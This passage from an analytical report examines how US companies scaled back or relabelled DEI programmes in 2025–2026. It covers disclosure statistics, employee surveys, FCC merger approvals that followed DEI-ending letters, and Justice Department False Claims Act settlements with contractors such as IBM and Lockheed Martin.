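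The fall was steeper over two years. *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*, a study by Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy from the law firm Orrick, found that the share of S&P 500 companies with some diversity-related disclosure in their 10-K fell from 97% in 2024 to 55% in early 2026. The share using "DEI" or a similar term fell from 90% to 8%. An earlier Orrick count, in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolving DEI Disclosure Practices in SEC Filings* (2025), had put that share at 34% by mid-2025. The Conference Board found that only 11% had removed the acronym by then, but Orrick also counted similar terms. A company that had always written "diversity and inclusion" in full had no acronym to remove.

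The 2026 figures cover the 417 companies that filed between January and March, while the 2024 figures cover a whole year. Including the remaining 83 or so companies could not bring the shares back to their 2024 levels. The share of the whole index with some diversity disclosure would be about 62% if all of them had it and about 46% if none did. The share using "DEI" or a similar term would be at most 23%.

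Timing explains part of the difference between the two years. About two-thirds of public companies have financial years that end in December, so their annual reports were nearly due when Trump issued his orders in January 2025. The 2025 filings therefore show what companies could change in a few weeks. Delikat and colleagues found that 74% of financial companies in the S&P 500 significantly revised their diversity disclosure in 2025 and only 4% removed it, compared with 40% and 19% across the whole index. A year later, the share of financial companies with any such disclosure had fallen from 94% to 60%, so some that first reworded their disclosure later deleted it.

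Delikat and colleagues found large falls in references to diverse candidate slates, diversity goals in hiring and staff networks, while disclosure about pay equity stayed about the same. Companies therefore removed several of the items most open to a discrimination complaint, which fits a response to pressure better than it fits cheap talk. The vocabulary also changed. Among companies that still wrote about workforce diversity in 2026, 75% used "inclusion", 53% "culture" and only 40% "diversity".

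### Why the counts disagree

Two other counts covered the hundred or so largest companies. The *2025 Corporate Governance & Executive Compensation Survey* (2025), by the international law firm A&O Shearman, counted the companies that used the term "diversity" when describing their workforce in annual reports. It also counted those that used the term in proxy statements, the documents companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting, and those whose executive bonus plans referred to diversity or inclusion. The Russell 3000 in the table is an index of the 3,000 largest US public companies.

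| Share of companies, 2024 → 2025 | 100 largest | S&P 500 | Russell 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diversity" in the annual report | 96% → 36% | 93% → 37% | 74% → 36% |
| "Diversity" or similar in the proxy statement | 99% → 88% | 99% → 84% | 98% → 85% |
| Diversity or inclusion in bonus plans | 72% → 45% | 68% → 35% | 42% → 19% |

The word "diversity" disappeared from annual reports but survived in the proxy statements that the same companies issued the same spring. Securities rules have long required companies to explain in the proxy statement whether the board considers diversity when it chooses nominees, and boards often use the word there to mean a mix of skills and careers. A search of proxy statements alone would therefore suggest that little had changed.

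HR Brew's *More than half of the Fortune 100 has changed public-facing DEI language* found that about 63 of the 100 largest US companies by revenue had rebranded or removed DEI messages on their websites since the summer of 2024, 54 of them after the election. The period after the election was longer than the one before it, so the pace of changes rose by less than the split of 54 to nine suggests.

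HR Brew's 63 and the 60-point fall in "diversity" in the annual reports of A&O Shearman's top 100 measure different things, although the numbers are close. HR Brew counted any rebranding, while A&O Shearman counted whether a term appeared. CVS, for example, renamed its programme "Inclusion and Belonging" on its website in the summer of 2025. HR Brew counts that as a change, whatever CVS wrote in its 10-K, though the company's overall message seems to have changed little. The two samples also differ, because A&O Shearman chose its hundred companies by market value as well as revenue. This brings in highly valued technology firms such as CrowdStrike and leaves out CVS, MetLife and Walgreens, which HR Brew singled out for quietly changing their sites.

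Website changes also reveal little about whether a company's programmes changed. MetLife removed references to a diversity council and goals for 2030 from its website, and did not comment when HR Brew asked whether the programmes still existed. Jarvis Sam, who runs a DEI consultancy, told HR Brew that many companies had "ended the word and kept the work", and others had done the opposite.

### Targets, pay and published figures

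Bonus plans are closer to conduct than the wording of an annual report, because they affect what executives earn. The fall in the table continued a smaller one, from 76% of S&P 500 companies in 2023 to 68% in 2024. A&O Shearman's figures are higher than the 55% for 2023 and 41% for 2024 that other researchers found, because it counted any reference to diversity or inclusion. The Center On Executive Compensation (2025) reported that 29% of companies kept DEI measures in 2025 and 41% disclosed none in either year. The remaining 30% or so changed, presumably most of them by dropping the measure.

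Even so, dropping diversity measures from bonuses may not have changed managers' incentives much. The Conference Board describes the old measures as typically qualitative or lightly weighted, and notes that more companies now tie pay to broader aims such as talent development and employee engagement. Some of those may be the old goals under a safer name. Some companies may also have stopped mentioning a measure that had applied, because proxy statements from spring 2025 mostly describe pay for 2024, under plans that boards had approved before the election.

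Companies also published fewer figures that outsiders could use to check their promises. Among the 188 S&P 500 companies that had published workforce data in both years by mid-July 2025, the share disclosing how many women they had in management fell from 71.2% to 55.1% in a year, a drop of about 30 companies (ESG Dive, 2025). This sample leaves out any company that stopped publishing workforce data altogether, so the real fall was probably larger. Reporting on racial minorities in the whole workforce held steady. If fear of lawsuits about race had been the main reason for publishing less, that figure should have been among the first that companies dropped.

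Disclosure about boards fell further. Axios' *How many women on the board?* (2025) reported that 60% of S&P 500 companies disclosed the number of women directors in 2025, down from 91%, and 45% disclosed directors' race or ethnicity, down from 72%. HR Brew's *As government pressure against DEI grows, companies go quiet* (2025) reported that the share of companies giving no gender figures for their boards rose from 1.4% to 28.7%. The Conference Board's *At Big Companies, Board Diversity Disclosure Falls by Over 30%* (2025), released later, put the drop in racial and ethnic disclosure, relative to the 2024 share, at 32% for the S&P 500 and 40% for the Russell 3000. The Axios figures imply a relative drop of about 38% for the S&P 500, and the difference may come from companies that filed later in the year.

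Much of this disclosure had been mandatory. Nasdaq required its listed companies to publish a table of their directors' diversity until a federal appeals court struck down the rule in December 2024. The rule did not apply to companies on the New York Stock Exchange, which make up 61 of A&O Shearman's top 100. If the S&P 500 divides in roughly the same way, the end of the rule could account for the whole 30-point fall only if more than three-quarters of the index's Nasdaq companies stopped reporting the number of women directors. It could therefore explain a good part of the change, though probably not all of it. Missing figures also don't mean that the boards changed.

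Participation in outside rankings fell the most. Fortune 500 participation in the Human Rights Campaign's Corporate Equality Index dropped from 377 companies to 131 in the 2026 edition, according to Hotspots Magazine's *More than half of Fortune 500 abandon HRC LGBTQ survey* (2026). Dustin DeVito of 1792 Exchange, a conservative watchdog, told Fox News (2026) that participation had levelled off in 2025 and had never before fallen by a double-digit percentage. Parisi (2026), in *Human Rights Campaign's Equality Index sees a 65% decline in Fortune 500*, reported that 1,450 businesses took part in total, roughly as many as in the previous edition, so around 250 others must have replaced the large companies that left.

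The Human Rights Campaign noted that many of the companies that left hold federal contracts. It also found that implementation of the policies it measures had held steady or increased on every criterion. This is weak evidence about the companies that left, because the comparison may cover only those that still sent in data, which would leave out the companies most likely to have cut something. The campaign also has an interest in showing that its standards have survived. But a company can stop answering a questionnaire without changing its health insurance or its rules against discrimination, so the fall from 377 to 131 does not show that 246 companies abandoned their policies.

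### What employees report about programmes

The best evidence on programmes comes from *A new path to inclusion* (Shaffer, Glasgow and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Meltzer Center at New York University's law school and Catalyst, a non-profit that promotes women's advancement at work. It covered 2,267 employees of medium and large US organisations in January and February 2026. About 80% said that their organisation remained committed to diversity, fairness and inclusion and showed it through its actions. Over three years, 34% reported a decrease in their organisation's level of effort and about 43% reported an increase. The survey's headline figure of 77% of organisations changing their level of effort combines these two groups, so it does not measure retreat.

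Among employees, 55% said their organisation had publicly signalled a move away from DEI, but only 34% reported a decrease in effort. The results differed sharply between federal contractors and other employers.

| Employees reporting that their organisation | Federal contractors | Other employers |
|---|---|---|
| Increased its inclusion efforts | 32% | 52% |
| Made no change | 17% | 27% |
| Decreased its inclusion efforts | 51% | 20% |
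| Publicly signalled a move away from DEI | 70% | 41% |

Contractors' employees reported cuts two and a half times as often as other employees, which is roughly what the model of audiences predicts for companies that need something from Washington. David Glasgow of the Meltzer Center similarly argued in Catalyst's *Most US companies remain committed to fair and inclusive workplaces* (2026) that scrutiny of contractors was a stronger cause of the cuts than the legal environment in general. The comparison doesn't prove this, because contractors may also differ from other employers in size and industry. The gap between announcements and cuts was about 20 points whether or not companies had federal contracts, so political pressure cannot fully explain why companies announced more than they did.

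The survey is seriously flawed as a measure of reversals because only people whose company had DEI programmes could take part, so it missed any company that had ended them completely. ESG Dive cites a July 2025 report by Resume.org, a website for job seekers, in which 20% of companies had scrapped their programmes since Trump's re-election. That figure may be unreliable, but it gives an idea of the possible error. If a fifth of companies had ended everything and the Catalyst results held for the rest, the share that had cut back would be 47% instead of 34%, and the share that had signalled a retreat would be about 64%, assuming every company that ended its programmes said so.

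Respondents also had to judge what counted as a decrease. Shaffer and colleagues give the example of a company that ends some ineffective programmes and expands the rest, which one employee might call a cut and another an increase. Nearly half of the respondents held senior or executive posts and may have viewed their employer's efforts favourably. The three-year window began in early 2023, so some of the increases may predate the retreat. Executives gave a similar account earlier. The employment law firm Littler (2025) surveyed nearly 350 of them before Trump's inauguration and a similar number after it, and most said their organisations had maintained or increased their commitments over the previous year.

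Payroll records would be stronger evidence than word counts, since a company that keeps a programme under another name still has to pay the people who run it. Counting job titles that contain "diversity" would have the same weakness as counting words, because companies that rename a programme often rename the jobs too. Some cuts are clear without payroll records. Tractor Supply announced that it was eliminating its DEI jobs, and Meta disbanded its DEI team.

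However, more companies reported that a board committee oversaw DEI. In The Conference Board's sample, the number rose from 56 to 60 of 107 S&P 500 companies and from 136 to 246 of 716 Russell 3000 companies. The Conference Board interprets this as companies moving DEI into internal governance while saying less in public. But the sample consists of companies that updated their board or committee charters in 2025 to address DEI oversight, which makes an increase likely. A committee may also oversee DEI in order to find legal risks and shut programmes down. The totals are net of the 11 S&P 500 companies and 28 Russell 3000 companies that stopped naming a committee.

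### Comparing the United States with Europe

If US politics caused the retreat, companies should have retreated less where the US government has little power over them. European companies' published figures are a poor test of this, because a company that still reports on women in management may only be following a rule. The Conference Board pointed out in 2025 that the European Union's sustainability reporting directive and several international standards ask for more detailed and consistent workforce data than many US companies now provide. A US multinational may even have to publish in Europe the kind of data it has removed from its filings at home.

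Voluntary targets would give a better test. If a company kept a target for its worldwide business but exempted its US operations, its managers' general opinion of DEI could not explain the difference, because the same managers would have made both decisions. The cause would have to be something about the United States, but it could be the courts or American customers instead of the administration. The contractor comparison is still more direct evidence on federal pressure because it holds the country constant.

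### How much of the change was language

In the Orrick figures, the share of S&P 500 companies using "DEI" or a similar term in their 10-K fell by 82 points between 2024 and early 2026, while the share with any diversity disclosure fell by 42. Even if every company that deleted all such disclosure had previously used the term, at least roughly 40 of the 82 points, or nearly half, must come from companies that dropped the label but still wrote about the subject. The rest is evidence only that companies stopped describing their programmes to investors.

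The Catalyst survey gives a separate estimate, based on what employees saw. In it, 55% reported a public retreat and 34% a decrease in effort, so at least 21 of every 55 who saw a retreat, or 38%, worked for an organisation that had not cut back. Allowing for a fifth of companies that had ended their programmes entirely lowers this to about 26%. Both figures are minimums because they assume that every company that made cuts also announced them, and some cut quietly. Probably between a quarter and a half of the visible retreat was only a change of language. The strongest evidence of changed behaviour concerns hiring goals, diversity measures in bonus plans and, at some companies, the DEI teams themselves.

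Changing only the wording can be the most profitable kind of reversal if the government judges companies by their documents and employees judge them by their programmes. In the invented example with a powerful new government, the company lost 6 from its employees' reaction, 4 because they disliked the new policy and 2 because it broke a promise. If it keeps the programmes and changes only the public commitment, it may avoid the loss of 4, raising its total gain from 19 to 23. The strategy fails if officials examine the programmes themselves. In February 2026 the head of the federal employment regulator warned the 500 largest US companies that relabelled programmes could also be unlawful.

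## Merger approvals granted after companies ended diversity programmes

Between March 2025 and February 2026, the telecommunications and media companies T-Mobile, Verizon, Skydance, AT&T and Charter wrote to the Federal Communications Commission promising to end or limit DEI programmes. Soon afterwards, sometimes the next day, the commission approved deals they wanted. These approvals are the clearest sign that a company could profit from a reversal, but it is harder to establish that the reversals caused the approvals.

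### The public-interest review

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies in the United States. Under the Communications Act of 1934, anyone who wants to take over a company with FCC licences needs the agency's consent. The Justice Department also reviews large mergers for harm to competition, but it has to go to court to stop one, whereas the FCC can withhold its consent.

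The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) on Verizon's purchase of Frontier, a broadband company, describes the test for approving a deal. FCC staff check whether the transfer would break a statute or rule, then look for harms to the public and weigh them against the benefits. The companies must prove the benefits by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. A benefit counts only if it results from the transaction, can be verified and will probably reach consumers. The FCC can attach conditions to its approval. If it cannot find that a deal serves the public interest, it must send the application to a hearing, which can last long enough to end the deal.

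Brendan Carr, a Republican who became FCC chairman when Trump took office, ended the agency's own DEI work on January 21, 2025, and opened an investigation of the cable company Comcast's DEI practices three weeks later. On February 27 he wrote to Verizon's chief executive about the company's "continued promotion of DEI" and asked Verizon to resolve the matter with the FCC staff who were reviewing its pending transactions. He said these staff knew the company best, but the request also meant that Verizon had to discuss its DEI programmes with the officials who were deciding on its merger.

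In a March interview, Carr encouraged businesses seeking FCC approval to "get busy" ending what he called invidious forms of DEI discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC’s Carr Threatens to Block M&A for Companies With DEI* (2025). He named deals involving Paramount, Verizon and T-Mobile. TheWrap's *FCC Chair Threatens to Block M&A for Companies That Embrace DEI Policies* reported his legal reasoning that the FCC may approve only deals that serve the public interest, and that he saw no way to conclude that a deal did so if the company still promoted such discrimination.

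### The letters and the approvals

| Deal | Company's letter | FCC approval |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile and Lumos (fibre broadband) | March 27, 2025 | March 28, 2025 |
| Verizon and Frontier (fibre broadband and telephone) | May 15, 2025 | May 16, 2025 |
| T-Mobile and Metronet (fibre broadband) | July 8, 2025 | July 9, 2025 |
| T-Mobile and UScellular (mobile) | July 8, 2025 | July 11, 2025 |
| Skydance and Paramount (film and television) | July 22, 2025 | July 24, 2025 |
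| AT&T and some of UScellular's spectrum licences | December 1, 2025 | December 2025 |
| Charter and Cox (cable) | Posted February 27, 2026 | February 27, 2026 |

In a cautious first letter, T-Mobile's general counsel, Mark Nelson, told Carr that the company was conducting a "comprehensive review" of its DEI policies and had already changed or ended some of them. The FCC approved T-Mobile's joint venture to buy Lumos a day later, and the deal closed on April 1, according to the Benton Institute's *T-Mobile announces DEI changes in pursuit of Lumos*. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile updates DEI to get its Lumos fiber deal approved* reported that the company's DEI web page had disappeared.

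In July, while the Metronet and UScellular deals still awaited approval, Nelson wrote again to say that T-Mobile was ending its DEI policies "not just in name, but in substance", Fierce Network reported. The company would have no jobs or teams focused on DEI and would remove references to it from its websites and training materials. Carr said he was pleased (Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Ending DEI Programs as it Seeks FCC Approval for 2 Deals* (2025)). T-Mobile may have offered more this time because it needed approval for two deals, or the review it announced in March may have finished. The practical change was probably modest, since only a "handful" of employees had worked on diversity and inclusion, and they moved to other work in human resources (*T-Mobile follows orders from Trump FCC*).

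Verizon's letter was the most detailed of those about the telephone companies' deals. Verizon removed a goal of increasing the share of women and minorities in its US workforce from its annual bonus plan, and a supplier diversity measure from its managers' pay. It dropped numerical targets for spending with diverse suppliers, stopped taking part in outside surveys, and promised that no hiring, training or development programme would be limited by race or sex. It also closed its "Diversity and Inclusion" website and agreed to apply all these changes to Frontier. Like T-Mobile, it wrote that the changes were not just new names for the same practices. FCC staff accepted the promise as "firm and definite" and expected it to prevent "DEI discrimination" in the merged company.

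Paramount pulled back several DEI programmes in February 2025, citing Trump's executive order, while its merger with Skydance was pending (Fortune (2025)). In July, Skydance promised that the merged company would have no DEI programmes and would appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS, Paramount's television network. Paramount also agreed that month to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over a CBS interview. The Federal Communications Commission approved the merger by two votes to one. Because the companies made several concessions at once, it is hard to tell how much the DEI promise contributed to the approval.

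AT&T told Carr in December, while seeking consent to buy about $1 billion of spectrum licences (rights to use particular radio frequencies), that it had no roles focused on DEI and would not create any. Charter's letters about its $34.5 billion purchase of Cox appeared on the FCC's website shortly before the agency approved the deal. By then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves $34.5 Billion Charter-Cox Merger* (2026), Carr had made clear that approval required a promise to end DEI.

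Later disputes over FCC approvals have mostly concerned matters other than diversity programmes. When the FCC let the broadcaster Nexstar buy Tegna in March 2026, its one Democratic commissioner, Anna Gomez, called the approval "flatly illegal" and part of a "billionaire bypass" for Trump's supporters (TV Technology's *Carr Defends Nexstar/Tegna Merger, Provides Details on Disney-Owned Station Enforcement Action*). In September 2026 she criticised Paramount's planned acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery, mainly over media concentration and the FCC's decision to allow almost complete indirect foreign ownership (Talkers' *FCC’s Gomez Criticizes Paramount Settlement* (2026)). Paramount, now controlled by Skydance, had made its DEI promise more than a year earlier and had little left to concede on the subject.

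### Whether the programmes were discriminatory

Carr's case for raising DEI in a merger review depends on his claim that the programmes were discriminatory. He wrote to Verizon that civil rights law had long condemned such discrimination, even if the programmes were new. As evidence he cited Verizon's public statements in support of DEI, a report that it was using those statements to recruit, and training documents published by the conservative activist Christopher Rufo. If a company does discriminate, an agency that must protect the public interest has good reason to object.

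Carr's letter did not identify anyone who had lost a job or a promotion because of race or sex. The Supreme Court opinions he quoted concerned the use of race by governments, while Title VII governs private employers. The FCC also reviews whether a buyer has the character and other qualifications to hold licences, but its staff found no reason to re-examine Verizon's qualifications. The critics' legal objection to numerical goals could apply to Verizon's bonus plan. But Verizon also promised to delete the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" from its websites, which does not affect anyone's chance of being hired.

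Verizon described its old policies differently to different regulators. It told Carr that some DEI practices "could be associated with discrimination". Five weeks later, it had to explain the changes to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also had to approve the merger. In *Second Supplemental Testimony of Rudolph M. Reyes*, Reyes (2025) testified for Verizon that the company did not believe its previous policies had been discriminatory, and that it had changed them because of the shift in federal policy and the FCC's inquiry. Few companies have attributed a reversal so directly to pressure from a regulator.

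Gomez regards the approvals as rewards for giving in to that pressure. She called the FCC's treatment of the companies "sinister" and said that Verizon had dropped programmes meant to make hiring fairer (Communications Daily's *Gomez Criticizes FCC Order Approving Verizon/Frontier* (2025)). She also objected that staff had approved a $20 billion deal without a commission vote, which denied her a chance to dissent formally. After the Charter approval, she called DEI discrimination "a myth" and said it was "shameful" for any company to endorse the claim (TV Technology's *FCC Approves Merger Creating Nation’s Largest Cable, Broadband Provider* (2026)). Calling it a myth goes too far, since some employers had reserved fellowships for particular groups. Her criticism of the Verizon approval is stronger, because the FCC obtained extensive changes without finding that the company had broken the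 law.

### Whether the deals would have passed anyway

The Verizon order is good evidence that the merger would have passed on its ordinary merits. Nobody filed a petition to deny it. Staff found no material harm to the public, partly because about 97% of the locations that both companies served had at least one other high-speed provider. The main benefit they identified was Verizon's ability to pay for more fibre. They discussed DEI in one of the order's 37 numbered paragraphs, and the rest of their reasoning would support approval without it.

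The FCC may have decided on its next-day approvals earlier. Staff must have prepared most of the Verizon order before the letter arrived, because they could hardly have analysed competition across 25 states in a day. They may have been waiting only for the letter, or both sides may have arranged the timing of a decision that was already certain. Reyes testified that Verizon's commitments had been "material" to the FCC's approval, but Verizon had a reason to emphasise their importance, because it wanted California to avoid imposing conditions that conflicted with them.

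FCC staff also treated DEI differently from other issues raised about the companies. They rejected a union's request for commitments on service quality and staffing, and smaller carriers' request that Verizon and Frontier modernise the way they exchange calls, because those problems existed before the merger. Verizon's DEI programmes also existed before the merger, yet staff discussed its promise to end them among the benefits of the deal. The merger would extend Verizon's new policies to Frontier, but Frontier's witness testified that its policies already met the FCC's objectives and would stay the same without the merger. The merger itself therefore seems to have contributed little on DEI, which suggests that the FCC's leadership wanted the change for its own sake.

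The length of the reviews gives mixed evidence of pressure over DEI. The FCC has an informal target of 180 days, normally counted from the public notice that opens an application for comment. It approved Verizon's deal 189 days after that notice, which gives little sign that it delayed the deal. The Metronet review took 292 days, although nobody opposed the deal and staff found no likely harms (FCC's *Domestic Section 214 Application Granted for the Transfer of Control* (2025)). The UScellular review had reached day 253 by the week of T-Mobile's second letter. Those delays could reflect pressure over DEI, but they could also have other causes. The agency's leadership changed in January 2025, and the Metronet applicants were still adding information in May. Slow reviews also occurred before DEI became an issue. The FCC approved Verizon's purchase of TracFone, a prepaid mobile company, in November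 2021, more than a year after the companies announced it.

The companies may also have benefited because the FCC attached few conditions to its approvals. In the UScellular order, FCC staff rejected requests for conditions on roaming, employment and handset unlocking, among other things. The Rural Wireless Association, whose members feared losing roaming agreements, complained of "complete rubber stamping" (Fierce Network's *T-Mobile's UScellular acquisition gets FCC nod*). John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had asked the FCC to reject the Charter deal, said the agency had required nothing that Charter was not already planning to do. If dropping DEI spared a company costly obligations to customers or competitors, the company gave up little for what it gained. But the FCC had refused to impose conditions on pre-existing problems before Carr became chairman, and a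 Republican majority might have imposed few conditions anyway.

The companies also made concessions unrelated to DEI. Verizon sent a second letter on May 15 promising better terms for the contractors who build its mobile towers, and FCC staff accepted that promise as "firm and definite" too. T-Mobile also made commitments to tower crews. Charter promised to bring Cox's overseas jobs to the United States within 18 months and pay Cox workers at least $20 an hour (TheWrap's *FCC Approves $34.5 Billion Charter-Cox Merger*). Some of these promises benefit people the administration wanted to help, so a company might have won favour without changing its DEI programmes.

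The best test would be a company that openly kept its DEI programmes while the FCC reviewed its merger, but no such case is well documented. The FCC was still investigating Disney in March 2026, partly over DEI, but that is weak evidence of how the agency would have decided on a merger. Paul Goodman, a lawyer at the Center for Accessible Technology, told Fortune that the companies might have had a good legal case if they had fought, because the FCC rarely sets conditions unrelated to effects on consumers. His organisation also took part in California's review of the Verizon deal, so he was not a neutral observer. But the companies wanted to close quickly, and winning in court might have taken longer than the merger agreements allowed.

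The FCC would probably have approved most of these deals eventually, so the letters more likely affected the timing than the outcome. Faster approval could still be worth a great deal to a company with billions of dollars tied up in a purchase. In the model of a reversal described earlier, the government's power over a company can come from its ability to delay a decision, even when it has little justification for refusing.

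### Whether the FCC can enforce the promises

Verizon's letter has no expiry date and sets no penalty for breaking the promises. As proof of compliance, Verizon offered only confirmation that it had told its employees about the changes, and it added that its practices "may evolve". FCC staff relied on the promises in their reasoning but did not include them in the ordering clauses, which grant the application. They could have written an explicit condition, as in the Metronet decision, where they kept a limit on the costs that certain companies can recover from federal subsidies. It is uncertain whether a court would treat Verizon's promises as binding without similar wording.

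The FCC's practical leverage comes from future deals, since a large telephone company will need its consent again. The next chairman will inherit that leverage, but may ignore companies' promises to end diversity programmes or want the opposite. A company that restored its programmes under a friendlier administration might face little punishment from the FCC, though it would have to explain another change of position to everyone else.

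Verizon also had to deal with a regulator that wanted diversity programmes, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). California requires large telephone companies to report each year on their purchases from businesses owned by women, minorities, disabled veterans and LGBT people, and to have plans for increasing them. The CPUC sets goals but does not punish companies for missing them. Verizon had reported that 17.22% of its 2024 purchases came from these businesses, against an overall goal of 22.5%. It proposed to comply through a $5 billion national programme for small businesses of every kind, arguing that many of the businesses helped would belong to the groups California wanted to support.

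The administrative judge in charge of the case wrote that spending $500 million without specific goals for minority-owned businesses looked like "a step backward" (Broadband Breakfast's *California Public Utilities Judge Seeks Diversity Goals in Verizon Merger*). Verizon objected to conditions that would contradict what it had promised the FCC, so it could use its commitment to one regulator to resist the demands of another. The CPUC nevertheless included supplier diversity protections when it approved the merger in January 2026, and its staff will monitor and enforce them.

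## Legal and financial threats against companies that kept their programmes

Most large companies had no merger awaiting approval in 2025, so they had less to gain from pleasing Washington than Verizon or Paramount did, but they could still lose money. The Justice Department began to treat DEI programmes at federal contractors as a kind of fraud. By November 2026, four contractors had agreed to pay it more than $85 million in total, according to Legal 500's *Lockheed Martin’s $29.5 Million Settlement Reinforces DOJ’s Growing Scrutiny* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, also brought cases. At least two of the companies that paid had already ended some of their programmes.

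### How a diversity programme becomes a false claim

Most federal contracts require the company to certify that it does not discriminate by race, colour, national origin or sex. According to the Justice Department's *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination*, IBM gave that certification while knowingly maintaining practices that the government considered discriminatory. IBM allegedly tied bonuses to demographic targets through a "diversity modifier", required diverse interview slates, set race and sex goals for business units, and limited some training and mentoring to particular groups. If those practices were illegal, IBM had collected public money on the basis of a false certification.

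Under the False Claims Act of 1863, a company that loses in court owes three times the government's loss, plus civil penalties. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf, and the National Law Review puts their share at 15 to 30% of the money recovered. According to Delikat and colleagues, when the Justice Department started its Civil Rights Fraud Initiative in May 2025, it encouraged anyone who knew of discrimination by recipients of federal funds to consider bringing such a suit.

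In practice, the companies have paid about double the restitution amount. Claims Journal's *IBM Agrees to Pay Government $17 Million in DEI Settlement* (2026) reported that about $8.2 million of IBM's $17.1 million was restitution. Tripling that figure would have given $24.6 million before penalties. *DEI programs face continuing FCA scrutiny after Deloitte settlement* (Tarosky, Belk and colleagues, 2026) reported that the accounting firm Deloitte paid $21.5 million, of which $9.995 million was restitution. Both companies received credit for cooperating, and the government may also have accepted less because it was unsure of winning.

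In a False Claims Act case, the government must prove that the false statement was material to its decision to pay, and it was not certain to succeed against contractors with diversity programmes. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a requirement material in a contract is relevant but does not settle the question. A contractor could point out that agencies had kept paying it for years while it published its diversity goals, and that the government itself required contractors to take affirmative action until January 2025. Sidley's *DOJ Announces Second Settlement Resolving FCA Allegations Based on Employment Discrimination* questions whether anyone could have proved materiality against Deloitte. All four contractors settled, so no judge ruled on the point in their cases.

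### Executive Order 14398 and the courts

Trump signed Executive Order 14398 on March 26, 2026. Unlike his January 2025 order, it defines the conduct it prohibits. It bans "racially discriminatory DEI activities", meaning disparate treatment (intentional discrimination) based on race or ethnicity in recruitment, employment, contracting, programme participation or the use of a company's resources. The definition leaves out sex, although the government has also alleged sex discrimination in its contractor cases.

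The new contract clause, which agencies had to add to existing contracts by July 24, 2026, keeps the 2025 order's requirement that contractors accept compliance as material to payment. Contractors must also give the agency access to their books on request. A contractor that violates the clause can lose the contract and its eligibility for future ones. The clause applies to subcontractors several tiers down, and a contractor must report any subcontractor violation that it knows of or could reasonably have known of. Large contractors therefore have a reason to question their suppliers' programmes, even if those suppliers have never dealt directly with the government.

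Courts have let the orders stand, but on narrow grounds. A lower court initially blocked the 2025 orders, but in February 2026 the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the certification requirement because recipients only had to affirm that their programmes complied with existing anti-discrimination law. Higher Ed Dive's *Judge declines to block Trump’s March anti-DEI order for federal contractors* reports that the majority left groups free to challenge individual enforcement actions that misread that law.

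Judge Adam Abelson of the federal court in Maryland followed similar reasoning on October 14, when he refused to suspend Executive Order 14398. He thought a ban on "racially discriminatory DEI activities" might well have violated the First Amendment if Trump had left the phrase undefined, according to the National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring 'Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities'* (2026). Because the order defines the phrase, he read it as banning only what federal law already banned, and only in work done under a federal contract.

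The plaintiffs, who included diversity officers, university staff and construction contractors, withdrew their case two weeks later but kept the right to sue again. Although they had lost the motion, government lawyers had made several concessions in court, including that discussing historical racial disparities is not prohibited (National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398*, 2026). Several states have brought a separate challenge, which the administration has asked the court to dismiss (Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*).

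Abelson reads the order as posing little risk to a contractor whose programmes are lawful. But that protection mainly helps companies prepared to defend themselves in court. An investigation takes up money and management time long before a judge rules, and a contractor that depends on federal work may not want to fight its main customer.

### Who paid, and whether reversal helped

The table covers the four False Claims Act settlements and a fair-lending settlement with PayPal. All five companies denied wrongdoing or liability.

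| Company | Date (2026) | Payment | Main allegation | Had it already cut back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | April 10 | $17.1 million | Bonuses, interview slates and goals based on race and sex | Yes, in the first half of 2025 |
| PayPal | May | Fee waivers worth about $30 million | A 2020 fund for Black and minority-owned businesses | The fund was a one-time commitment |
| Deloitte | August 25 | $21.5 million, plus $2.4 million to Indiana and Florida | Diversity goals in performance reviews; restricted development programmes | Unclear |
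| Accenture | September 14 | $25 million | Goals that influenced hiring and promotion; restricted training | Partly: one restricted programme ended in February 2025 |
| Lockheed Martin | November 3 | $22 million, plus $7.5 million to employees | Race-based changes to a bonus list | Unclear |

IBM is the best evidence that reversal did not give companies immunity. HR Brew's *2025 in review* (2025) named it among the companies that announced rollbacks in the first half of that year, yet it became the first to settle with the Justice Department over DEI. The settlement covers conduct from January 2019 to the date of the agreement (Manatt's *DOJ Settles DEI Dispute With IBM For $17M*). The late end date may mean that some practices had continued, or the lawyers may have wanted to close off every possible claim. The department gave IBM credit for ending or modifying programmes and for disclosing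 facts early, but did not say how much the credit was worth.

The government objected to monthly reports at the consulting firm Accenture that used green, yellow or red to show managers how their unit compared with its race and sex goals. Goel (2026), in *Accenture to pay $25 million to settle US workplace discrimination claims*, also describes a training programme that reserved places by race and ran from August 2022 to February 2025. Accenture therefore ended the programme within weeks of Trump's orders, but 19 months later it still paid to settle the claims, which went back to 2017.

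The Justice Department described its PayPal case as a fair-lending investigation, and PayPal's status as a contractor played no part, though the National Law Review counts the case among the False Claims Act settlements. Insurance Journal's *PayPal to Waive $30M in Fees to Settle DOJ Probe* (2026) reported that the company had announced the $530 million fund in June 2020 as a one-time commitment, so by 2026 there was probably little left to withdraw. PayPal paid no separate fine (Fortune, 2026) but agreed to waive fees on $1 billion of transactions for small businesses that are veteran-owned or in farming, manufacturing or technology.

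The government's most serious allegations concerned Lockheed Martin, the defence contractor. From 2021, Lockheed gave an extra pay rise to the top 20% of employees in each business area. Managers nominated employees, and the company checked the lists for statistical outliers by race and sex. Lockheed instructed managers in writing to review any flagged list on merit alone. According to the government, personnel staff instead pressed managers to remove white employees and add minority ones, and a diversity director wrote that finding "at least 11 additional PoC adds" (people of colour) would clear the warning. If so, this was clearly intentional discrimination. Lockheed said it had settled to avoid the distraction and expense of litigation.

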